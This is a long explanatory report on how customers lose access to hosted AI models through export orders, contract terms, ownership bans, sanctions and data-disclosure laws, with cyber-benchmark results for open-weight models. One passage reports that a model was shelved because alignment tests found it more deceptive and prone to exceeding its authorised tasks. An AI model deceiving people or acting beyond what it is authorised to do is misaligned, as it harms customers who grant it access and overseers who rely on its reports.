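The March designation restricts the Pentagon and the companies that work for it. The export order of 12 June, which some observers saw as a continuation of the same quarrel, restricted Anthropic itself. After the designation, a hospital in Lyon, for example, could keep using Claude as before, but under the June order Anthropic risked prosecution if it let the hospital use Fable 5.

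The two kinds of ban also allow very different amounts of time to find a replacement. To avoid disrupting its own work, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude. The Commerce Department, which did not depend on the service being cut off, gave Anthropic's foreign customers no time.

Hegseth's post came closest to combining the two. It banned dealings with Anthropic, including by cloud companies that both work for the Pentagon and sell Claude. If the courts had let it stand, the hospital in Lyon could have lost its access to Claude through Amazon without any export order.

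## When the company itself withdraws or withholds a model

A developer can cut off a customer without an order from the US government. Its contracts let it suspend an account, stop serving a country or withdraw a model, and it has no general duty to release a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to block users in China, and both have held back new models because of safety concerns.

### What the contracts allow

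The leading American developers all limit the countries where customers can use their models. OpenAI supports its API only in the countries on its published list. Even tourists may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block anyone who uses the service from such a country or offers access to it there. A Berlin company that sells an app built on OpenAI's models to users in an unsupported country could therefore lose the service for its German users too.

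Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) also confine use to an "available region", although Google directs developers outside those regions to the version it sells through its cloud business. Anthropic lists the regions it serves in a separate Supported Regions Policy, which its *Commercial Terms of Service* make binding on business customers.

Anthropic can suspend a business customer that breaks its rules. It can also suspend service during an attack, if it "reasonably believes" that the law forbids serving the customer, if serving the customer would become much more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts Anthropic off. A Portuguese company could therefore lose access to Claude because of a dispute between Anthropic and a cloud provider.

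OpenAI can suspend business customers when the law requires it, when they breach the agreement or when it needs to prevent harm, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such contracts. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud can suspend customers immediately on four kinds of grounds. In September 2026, Google Cloud added as a ground the risk that a customer who pays in arrears will not pay.

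Customers get more warning when a company ends a service for good than when it suspends one. Anthropic must give a business customer 30 days' notice to end the contract without a reason, but can end it immediately if it believes the law requires that. It promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension. In terms filed with a British government marketplace, Google (2026) promises, with some exceptions, at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing a cloud service without offering a similar replacement.

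Individual subscribers have weaker protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company change or withdraw the service "at any time without notice", though it says it will try to give some. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, OpenAI promises advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues its services.

A customer who loses only one model will usually struggle to get a refund. Anthropic refunds part of a subscription if it cancels the subscription when the user hasn't breached its terms, but a subscriber who loses the newest model still has a subscription. Businesses often buy credits in advance. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) make these non-refundable, and OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) do the same except where the law requires a refund. Both companies' credits normally expire after a year.

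Companies can offer customers more than their contracts require. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing *Forbes*, reports that after the June shutdown Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, giving them until 20 June to cancel. The contract did not clearly require this, so customers cannot be sure of the same offer next time.

### Users in China and companies with Chinese owners

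OpenAI had never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many developers there reached them through virtual private networks or intermediaries. In June 2024 it told them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule more strictly rather than withdrawing a service it had agreed to provide, but the practical effect was much the same for Chinese start-ups that had built products on the API.

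The block depended on the user's location, so it affected an American working in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Paris. Eligible Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in a supported country such as Singapore.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies in unsupported regions from using subsidiaries elsewhere to access its models. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic named only China as an example, but The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and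 North Korea* also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Anthropic's ban was new in restricting customers based on their ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had done so a year earlier. An expert quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) described it more carefully as the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company.

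#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily resist, whatever its staff want. Such a subsidiary might use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military, or use distillation to train a competing model on Claude's answers.

The first two concerns explain why Anthropic looked at ownership as well as location. If Beijing can give orders to a parent company, moving an office to Singapore does little to reduce the risk. But the rule is very broad for that purpose. It also cuts off a Swedish furniture maker with a Chinese majority owner that only wants to use Claude for help with its catalogue.

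Distillation is a commercial concern as well as a security one. Anthropic's contract already forbids all customers from using Claude to build a competing model. The ownership rule is easier to enforce because Anthropic can refuse a whole group of customers without catching any of them copying Claude, but it also excludes customers who would never copy it.

#### How far the rule reaches

The 50 per cent figure is only an example of control, so a smaller stake may also be enough. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Munich. The Beijing company indirectly owns 36 per cent of the Munich firm (60 per cent of 60 per cent). But because it controls the holding company, which controls the Munich firm, Anthropic could reasonably treat the firm as barred.

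The rule applies to organisations, not their staff, so it does not cover a Chinese citizen employed by a French-owned company. The June order also covered foreign individuals. The Munich firm could regain access if its owners sold enough of their shares, but a foreigner covered by the June order could not become a US citizen within a few weeks.

Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule also affects customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic went further than OpenAI here too, because some Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Azure after OpenAI's block.

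#### What has changed since

Anthropic does not appear to have relaxed the rule. Its contract in November 2026 still required customers to follow the Supported Regions Policy and to help the company verify their identity. Anthropic says it will email customers when it changes the policy.

The ownership rule greatly widens the effect of any change to that policy. If Anthropic removed Turkey from its list, for example, a Turkish-owned company in Germany could lose access to Claude along with users in Istanbul. The 2025 rule reportedly took effect at once. Under the current contract, changes generally take effect after 30 days, and the regions policy is part of the terms, so the company in Germany would probably have a month to prepare. The delay would not apply if Anthropic was responding to a change in the law.

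The US government's November 2026 rule on data centres uses a similar ownership test but does not cover ordinary use of a hosted model. A small Chinese-owned office in Munich is therefore still more likely to lose access to Claude because of Anthropic's policy than because of American law.

### Models held back for safety

#### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, starting with 12 American companies.

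Anthropic chose these partners itself, as The Next Web notes, and focused on organisations responsible for software that many others rely on. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a few dozen partners, since one repair to a widely used operating system helps all its users. The approach favoured American companies, even without a rule against foreigners, because so many of the largest software suppliers are American. Most American businesses were also excluded, and nobody lost a model they had been using.

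#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

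OpenAI treated customers abroad and in the United States alike. They kept its existing models and got a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision may also have protected them. Mythos was dangerous mainly because malicious users could misuse it, but a model that exceeds its instructions can harm an honest customer who gives it access to company files.

#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

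The pause does not cover existing models, so customers who already use Claude can keep using it. The wording also allows a limited release to chosen partners. If those partners are mostly American, as they were for Mythos 5.1 in September, foreign customers could fall behind even though the pause does not distinguish by nationality. They also can't tell how long the pause will last, because its end depends on the quality of the filters rather than a set date.

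| Decision | Service withdrawn or model withheld | Treatment of foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on China, 2024 | Existing use blocked, though OpenAI had never supported it | Depended on location, whatever the user's nationality |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Existing service withdrawn and new sales refused | Depended on who controlled the company |
| Limited launch of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New model withheld from most customers | No formal difference, but the first 12 companies were American |
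| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | New model withheld from everyone | Same as Americans |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | New models withheld from general release | Same as Americans, unless selected partners get early access |

### How free are these decisions from government?

A company can restrict a model because officials want it to, even without a legal order. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June because the White House asked it to. Contracts make such requests easy to follow. Anthropic's terms for individuals allow it to comply with government "requests or requirements", so it can comply without officials showing that they have the power to issue an order.

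The ownership rule looks much more like Anthropic's own policy, since no public evidence shows that officials asked for it. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had acknowledged to the *Financial Times* that the rule would affect revenue. The company was urging Washington to tighten export controls at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had called publicly for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an advanced model.

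The first Glasswing launch was probably independent too. It came two months before the executive order on reviewing new models, when Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. That dispute is the best evidence that a developer can refuse the government, because Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite the threat to its revenue. It also showed other developers that refusing could be expensive.

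Government influence over Glasswing grew quickly, and by July officials were reportedly deciding who could join such programmes. The Next Web argues that this would give the government "de facto distribution authority over frontier AI" without any new law. Even if the reports are right, the authority would cover only early access to the most capable models, not the older ones that most customers use.

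The two safety delays of the autumn are harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave internal reasons, and no report mentions an official request. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. However, both companies had seen what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A developer might hold back a risky model because it worries about the risk, the government's reaction or both.

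Who a company excludes can be more revealing than the reason it gives. OpenAI's concern about deception applied equally to a bank in Ohio and a bank in Lisbon, and neither got GPT-6.1 Astra. A fear of hacking explains why Anthropic would give Mythos 5.1 only to carefully checked organisations, but not why they all had to be American. That requirement makes government influence more likely in Anthropic's case.

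### What a customer can do about it

A business that thinks Anthropic has wrongly cut it off must first try to settle the matter informally for 45 days. It can then go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area contract with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law and arbitrate in Dublin. All other customers must arbitrate in San Francisco.

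Suppose the Munich firm pays Anthropic €10,000 a month, and a wrongful cut-off costs it a contract worth €500,000. Anthropic's liability is limited to the previous 12 months' fees, or €120,000. The firm could not recover even that much for the lost contract, because the terms exclude lost business. They also exclude the cost of buying a substitute. If Anthropic had suspended the service on one of the permitted grounds, it would owe nothing.

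The contract allows the firm to ask a court to order Anthropic to restore the service. But if Anthropic had cut it off under the ownership rule, the firm would first have to explain why it was entitled to a service whose terms excluded it. It would probably do better to show that Anthropic had misunderstood the firm's ownership.

OpenAI's business customers also have to use arbitration and face a 12-month limit on damages. If OpenAI notifies them of a major reduction in the service, they have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Ending it then takes 30 days' written notice, according to ConductAtlas. Individuals outside Europe can appeal a suspension to OpenAI's support team. An appeal could correct a mistake about an account, but it would not make OpenAI release a model it had decided to withhold.

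If Anthropic withdraws a model because of an official order, it could rely on that order to end the contract immediately, so a customer's claim against the company would probably fail. The customer could sue the US government instead, as Legion LegalTech did in June. Suing is slow and expensive, but a court could set the order aside for everyone, while an arbitrator's decision normally binds only the two sides.

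Customers can at least negotiate a company's decision. The firm can explain itself to Anthropic, change its ownership or buy from OpenAI, whose published country rules depend on location. A large customer may also be able to negotiate better terms before it signs. Under an agreement approved in April 2026 for US federal buyers, OpenAI can suspend the overall service only for legal reasons or a security emergency, must keep providing it during a contract dispute and owes a partial refund if it discontinues something the buyer has paid for. OpenAI can still stop providing the service when the law requires it.

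## Sanctions cut-offs and compelled data disclosure

A government with authority over a provider can make it stop serving a customer or hand over what the customer has stored and typed. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) traced both powers to modern networks in which a few hubs carry much of the world's money and information. A state with authority over a hub can cut its adversaries off (the chokepoint effect) or learn what they are doing (the panopticon effect).

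"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper, argued that the United States could use financial messaging both to monitor other countries and to cut them off, as long as its allies agreed. Over the internet, the paper argued, it could only monitor them. American law let officials demand information from internet companies but gave them no way to require those companies to cut off other countries. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that this limit no longer holds for hosted AI models.

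Farrell has since restricted the theory to cases where the victim has no good alternative. In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023), he said that if Australia refused to sell China coal, Chinese buyers would pay more and find it elsewhere, but a global bank cut off from dollar clearing would stop being a global bank. The theory therefore applies better to a company that cannot open its own files than to a customer who lost Fable 5 and switched to another model.

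### How a sanctions listing stops a service

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The President signs an order describing whom officials may put on a sanctions list. Once they list someone, Americans may not provide that person with funds, goods or services. The order that President Trump signed against the International Criminal Court (ICC) in February 2025 covers "any services", according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*. An email account or a chatbot subscription would presumably count, although IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might protect a model's answers.

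Officials do not have to write to the provider the way the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. The provider compares its customer records with the sanctions list and decides what it has to stop. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* puts the criminal penalties for a violation at up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. The government can also impose civil fines without proving that the provider meant to break the rules. By comparison, a chatbot subscription at $20 a month brings in $240 a year.

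Providers therefore tend to cut off more than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. The sanctions' unclear wording encourages this. Zoé Paris, of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, told Justice Info that her colleagues ask every day what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Companies outside the United States also overcomply. Four organisations that sued over the ICC sanctions in August 2026 told the court that foreign banks and technology companies had refused to serve listed people because they feared losing access to the American financial system.

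### Who disconnected the ICC's prosecutor?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. Trump sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's applications for arrest warrants against Israeli officials. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Quell's sources were court staff, and Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment.

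Microsoft disputed the story within weeks. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had been talking to the court since February about the steps that led to the official's "disconnection". The company thus confirmed that Khan had lost the account, but did not say who had switched it off.

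Microsoft gave a fuller answer in February 2026, when British MPs questioned one of its vice-presidents, Hugh Milward. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Milward said that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's". The MP Martin Wrigley objected that Khan had no reason to give up the account and that Microsoft "had to follow" the sanction. Milward answered "We did", but added that the ICC controls its own users, just as Parliament's digital service decides which MPs have working email.

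Both versions may be largely true. An administrator at the court could have disabled the prosecutor's account after Microsoft explained what the sanctions meant for the court's contract. If so, the usual story is wrong about who disabled the account, but Milward's version should not reassure other customers much, because the court would hardly have disconnected its own prosecutor without the American sanctions. Microsoft's claim that it did not cut off the court is stronger, because only one person lost an account and everyone else's continued to work.

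#### From one official to the whole court

By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and both deputy prosecutors. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with the court. That gives the ICC until about 9 April 2027, far longer than Anthropic's customers had in June, but it has much more to replace. The court confirmed in October 2025 that it was moving from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative, but Justice Info found it still using Microsoft's products some time later.

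The EU could respond with its "blocking statute", a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". The statute might require Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to keep serving the court, even though its parent company could then be prosecuted under American law. The statute could not compel an American company with no European subsidiary to do anything.

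### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Europe can use a chokepoint too. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. The Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 per cent of Nayara. Because the EU named Nayara itself, companies did not have to work out whether Rosneft's stake amounted to control.

Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, which complained that it could not reach its own data, tools and products despite holding "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and about 7 per cent of its petrol stations, so a long interruption could have affected many people outside the dispute. The refinery cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft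 restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts, not to Microsoft's suspension.

EU sanctions may not have required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's service. They bind companies formed in the EU, and other companies for the business they do there. Microsoft is American and Nayara was a customer in India, but Microsoft's large European operations gave it a good reason to be careful. Nayara said that the suspension rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported.

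Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. The court issued a notice on 28 July, and Microsoft reconnected the company two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The judges closed the case and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was still in discussions with European officials, The Free Press Journal reported in *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

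Nayara recovered quickly partly because the sanctions came from neither India nor the United States. If the United States had sanctioned the company, Microsoft would have risked prosecution there by obeying an Indian court order to restore service, and such an order would probably not have brought the service back in two days.

### Has a listing cost anyone an AI model?

No public report describes anyone losing access to a frontier model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini because of a sanctions listing. In the nearest case, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa stopped responding to Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, after the United States sanctioned her in August 2025, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday. An e-book she had bought also disappeared from her device. Prost called such losses "small annoyances" that accumulate, and said the worst part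 was the uncertainty.

Listed people may be cut off from these models even though no case is known. A developer has no reason to announce that it closed one person's account, and someone who has just lost a bank account may not bother to mention losing access to a chatbot too.

The sanctions on the whole court could soon provide a clearer example. The prosecutor's office uses AI and machine learning to sort through the tips and evidence that people submit online. It stores evidence on eVault, from a Boston company, and reviews it with software from Relativity, a Chicago company. Unless the Treasury Department grants a licence, such American suppliers will presumably have to stop serving the court by April.

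### Ordering a provider to hand over data

The main American law on data that providers store abroad is the CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails it kept in Ireland. Under the act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

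It applies to companies that carry electronic communications or offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, which seems to include companies that host AI models. The company must also fall under the authority of American courts, but it does not have to be American. A French cloud company with enough business in New York could receive an order.

The act did not create a new kind of order. Investigators still use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which asks more of them for more private data:

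- To read content, such as a prompt or a patient's file, they normally get a search warrant. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime.
- To get other records, such as the times when a user logged in, they need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts".
- To get basic details, such as a subscriber's name and payment method, a subpoena is enough, and a judge does not have to approve it first.

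The order goes to the provider, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer. While investigators apply for a warrant, they can also ask the provider to keep its existing records for another 90 days, and they can renew that request once. For example, a developer that normally deletes prompts after 30 days and receives a preservation request on 1 October must keep everything it still has from September, even if the warrant takes until November.

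#### Challenging an order

The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if its customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies by signing a data agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have done. The EU has been negotiating one.

Without an agreement, a provider holding a French customer's data can still ask the judge to weigh the conflict with French and European law. Under the EU's data-protection law, a foreign court order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The judge may give the conflict some weight but can still order disclosure. The customer cannot object if nobody tells it about the order.

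### Foreign intelligence and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person, and requires American communications companies to help. A secret court approves the general procedures, usually for a year. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, after the House of Representatives failed to extend it. Congress had still not renewed it on 18 July, according to ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026). The surveillance could continue because the court had already approved it until March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). The court's orders are classified, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact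 of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* relies on lawmakers and congressional aides for its account that the court gave this approval in March. A foreign customer should therefore assume that collection can continue until at least March 2027.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. He added that Microsoft would contest requests that lacked a proper legal basis.

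Any lawyer for a company under American jurisdiction would have had to give the same answer to be truthful, though French critics of American cloud companies treated it as a confession. The answer shows that the legal power exists, but not how often anyone uses it. Customers also can't independently check Carniaux's assurance about the past, because the law can forbid a company to disclose an intelligence demand.

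### How the powers compare

| | Sanctions listing | CLOUD Act order | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A named person or organisation | Data connected with a suspected crime | Foreigners abroad who may have useful intelligence |
| Secrecy | The list is public | A judge can silence the provider | Classified |
| Harm | Loss of the service, and perhaps of stored files | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of confidentiality |
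| Speed | Immediate for individuals, six months for the ICC | Usually days or weeks, but covers older data too | Can continue for months or years |
| Remedy | A licence, removal from the list or a lawsuit | The provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order | The provider can go to the secret court |

A listed customer at least knows what has happened and can hire a lawyer, but in the ICC cases foreigners have had much less success than Americans. In July 2025 a federal judge protected two American legal experts who wanted to keep working with the court. An American prosecutor at the court also sued and received a Treasury licence about a week later. Francesca Albanese, a United Nations investigator, remains on the list. Her American husband and daughter won an order in her favour, but an appeals court suspended it, and two of its judges suggested that the First Amendment may not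 protect a foreigner acting abroad. Three ICC judges were still suing over their own listings when the US government sanctioned the whole court, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

Disclosing data does less visible damage than cutting off service, but it can't be undone. Microsoft could restore Nayara's service in two days. If a provider hands over a patient's psychiatric notes, an investigator who has read them will still know what they say even if the order is later ruled invalid.

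### Four protections for a French hospital

Suppose a hospital in Lille uses a hosted American model to summarise patient records. The hospital is very unlikely to appear on a sanctions list, but an export order could still cut off the service. Investigators or spies might also want its records, for example if it had treated a foreign minister or a suspected arms dealer.

| Protection | Against a cut-off | Against disclosure |
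|---|---|---|
| European data storage | None | Very little |
| Encryption keys held by the hospital | None | Good for stored files, poor for prompts |
| European operator | Partial, and probably temporary | Good, if no company under US jurisdiction can reach the data |
| Weights run locally | Strong | Strong against orders to a provider |

#### European data storage

Moving the records from Virginia to Paris does not protect them from a CLOUD Act order, which applies to any data the provider controls. It doesn't prevent a cut-off either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in every Amazon region in June, including the European ones. Milward, whose company sells European storage, told MPs that data on British soil was no "safer or more protected" than data elsewhere. He still recommended building data centres locally, but they mostly offer capacity and resilience.

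#### Keys held by the hospital

The hospital can protect an archive well by encrypting the files with its own keys before the provider stores them. An investigator with a valid warrant would then get unreadable data, and the CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt it.

Encryption protects data much less once it is sent to a model, which must normally process prompts in unencrypted form. When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's record, the hospital decrypts the record and sends it over an encrypted connection. The provider's server decrypts it again, splits the text into tokens and runs them through the model. The provider's machine holds the patient's history in readable form for those few seconds, and a copy remains there if the provider logs prompts.

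Two technologies could narrow this gap. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for a frontier model. "Confidential computing" decrypts the prompt only inside an isolated part of the chip, which is designed to keep the provider's staff from reading it. It is practical today, although the hospital has to trust the chip's design and the software around it.

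Holding its own encryption keys does not protect the hospital from a cut-off. If the provider closes the account, the hospital still has the keys but can't get the files, which is roughly the problem Nayara had. The hospital therefore needs a separate backup of its files.

#### A European operator

A European company can run American software in its own data centres. The German software company SAP has agreed with Microsoft to do this for German public bodies. SAP promises to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in an emergency such as government sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

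For confidentiality, the hospital should check who can access the data. If a European operator holds it and Microsoft's engineers cannot access it, an order to Microsoft would not yield any data. But the operator may be subject to such orders too. SAP does a lot of business in the United States, so an American court might claim jurisdiction over it and then consider whether it controls the data that Delos holds.

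After a cut-off, the operator can keep installed software running for a time but would eventually need updates. A closed AI model would be harder to keep running, because the developer would first have to put its weights on the operator's machines. Those weights would remain subject to American export rules in Europe, and the operator might comply with an American order even if no European law required it.

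Microsoft's own promises are useful but weaker. In April 2025, Smith said the company would "vigorously" contest any government order to halt its European cloud operations, and would arrange for service to continue if it was losing (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). A lawsuit could give the hospital some time, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if the courts upheld it.

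#### Weights run locally

The last option is to run a model on the hospital's own computers. No outside company then receives the prompts, so no provider can be forced to hand them over. American investigators would have to ask the French authorities for help, and intelligence agencies would have to break into the hospital's computers. French courts could still order disclosure, but the hospital would know about it and could object.

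Local weights also protect the hospital from a cut-off, provided that it holds a complete copy and the software does not have to check in with the vendor. Milward mentioned Azure Local, a Microsoft product that can run disconnected "over a period of time" for some kinds of work. The hospital would want to know how long that period lasts and what happens when it ends. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could achieve this kind of control over running models but could not train a frontier model.

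The hospital then has to do the security work that the provider would otherwise do. Its prompts would be out of reach of US courts, but criminals could get them if the hospital maintained its server poorly.

### When access depends on keeping data

The two powers overlap when a government or developer grants access on condition that someone monitors how customers use the model. For example, when the Commerce Department lifted its controls in June, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity. A developer has to examine prompts to detect misuse, and keep them to investigate a pattern that develops over several weeks.

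Requiring a developer to keep prompts as a condition of offering a model increases what a later order can obtain. If the developer must keep prompts for a month, a warrant can obtain a month of a hospital's questions that would otherwise be unavailable if the developer deleted each prompt immediately. The condition has this effect even if it doesn't mention the CLOUD Act, because the act covers whatever data the provider holds.

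US law generally bars providers from voluntarily giving the government the content of customers' messages. Exceptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life, disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property, and disclosures the customer consents to. A customer can give that consent in its contract, so the hospital should read the terms on reporting misuse as carefully as those on storage.

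The risk is greatest with the models that governments restrict most. If the hospital's security team used a model like Mythos 5 to look for holes in its network, the prompts and answers would reveal its unrepaired weaknesses. The developer would have good reason to keep these records, since a hacker attacking the hospital might type much the same prompts. A hospital that refused to let anyone store them might not be allowed to use the model.

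## What a customer who is cut off can use instead

Running a model locally protects the hospital in Lille only if the hospital can download one that is good enough for its work. A customer that loses a hosted model loses the difference in capability between that model and the best one it can still get. The same difference determines how much security a government gains by keeping the model from an adversary. If a free model could do everything Fable 5 can, a ban would inconvenience customers only while they switched and would hardly slow a hostile hacker. The ban would hurt both much more if no other available model were nearly as capable.

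The best substitute is often another closed model. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight models matter most if the US government restricts all the leading American models at once, or if a customer no longer wants to rely on any company that the government can order to stop serving it.

### The British-American test of Kimi K3

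In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model.

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far the model gets towards a working attack, from crashing V8 to making it run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The previous best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent.

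The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 vulnerabilities exploited to the final stage | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
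| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At 60 per cent per attempt, three are enough. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate of £65 for one full attempt at a similar simulated attack, so 22 would cost £1,430. But on a real network, 22 attempts would give defenders many more chances to notice the attacker. More attempts might not help with the V8 vulnerabilities, since Kimi K3 never reached the final stage.

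These success rates are rough, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and it contained a route the designers had deliberately included. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

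The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers get less from Fable 5 with its safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a hacker without special access, the gap between the models may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The tests measured only attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well Kimi K3 would summarise a patient's record.

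### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

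*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis in which AISI, the British institute, found that the cyber gap shrank during 2026.

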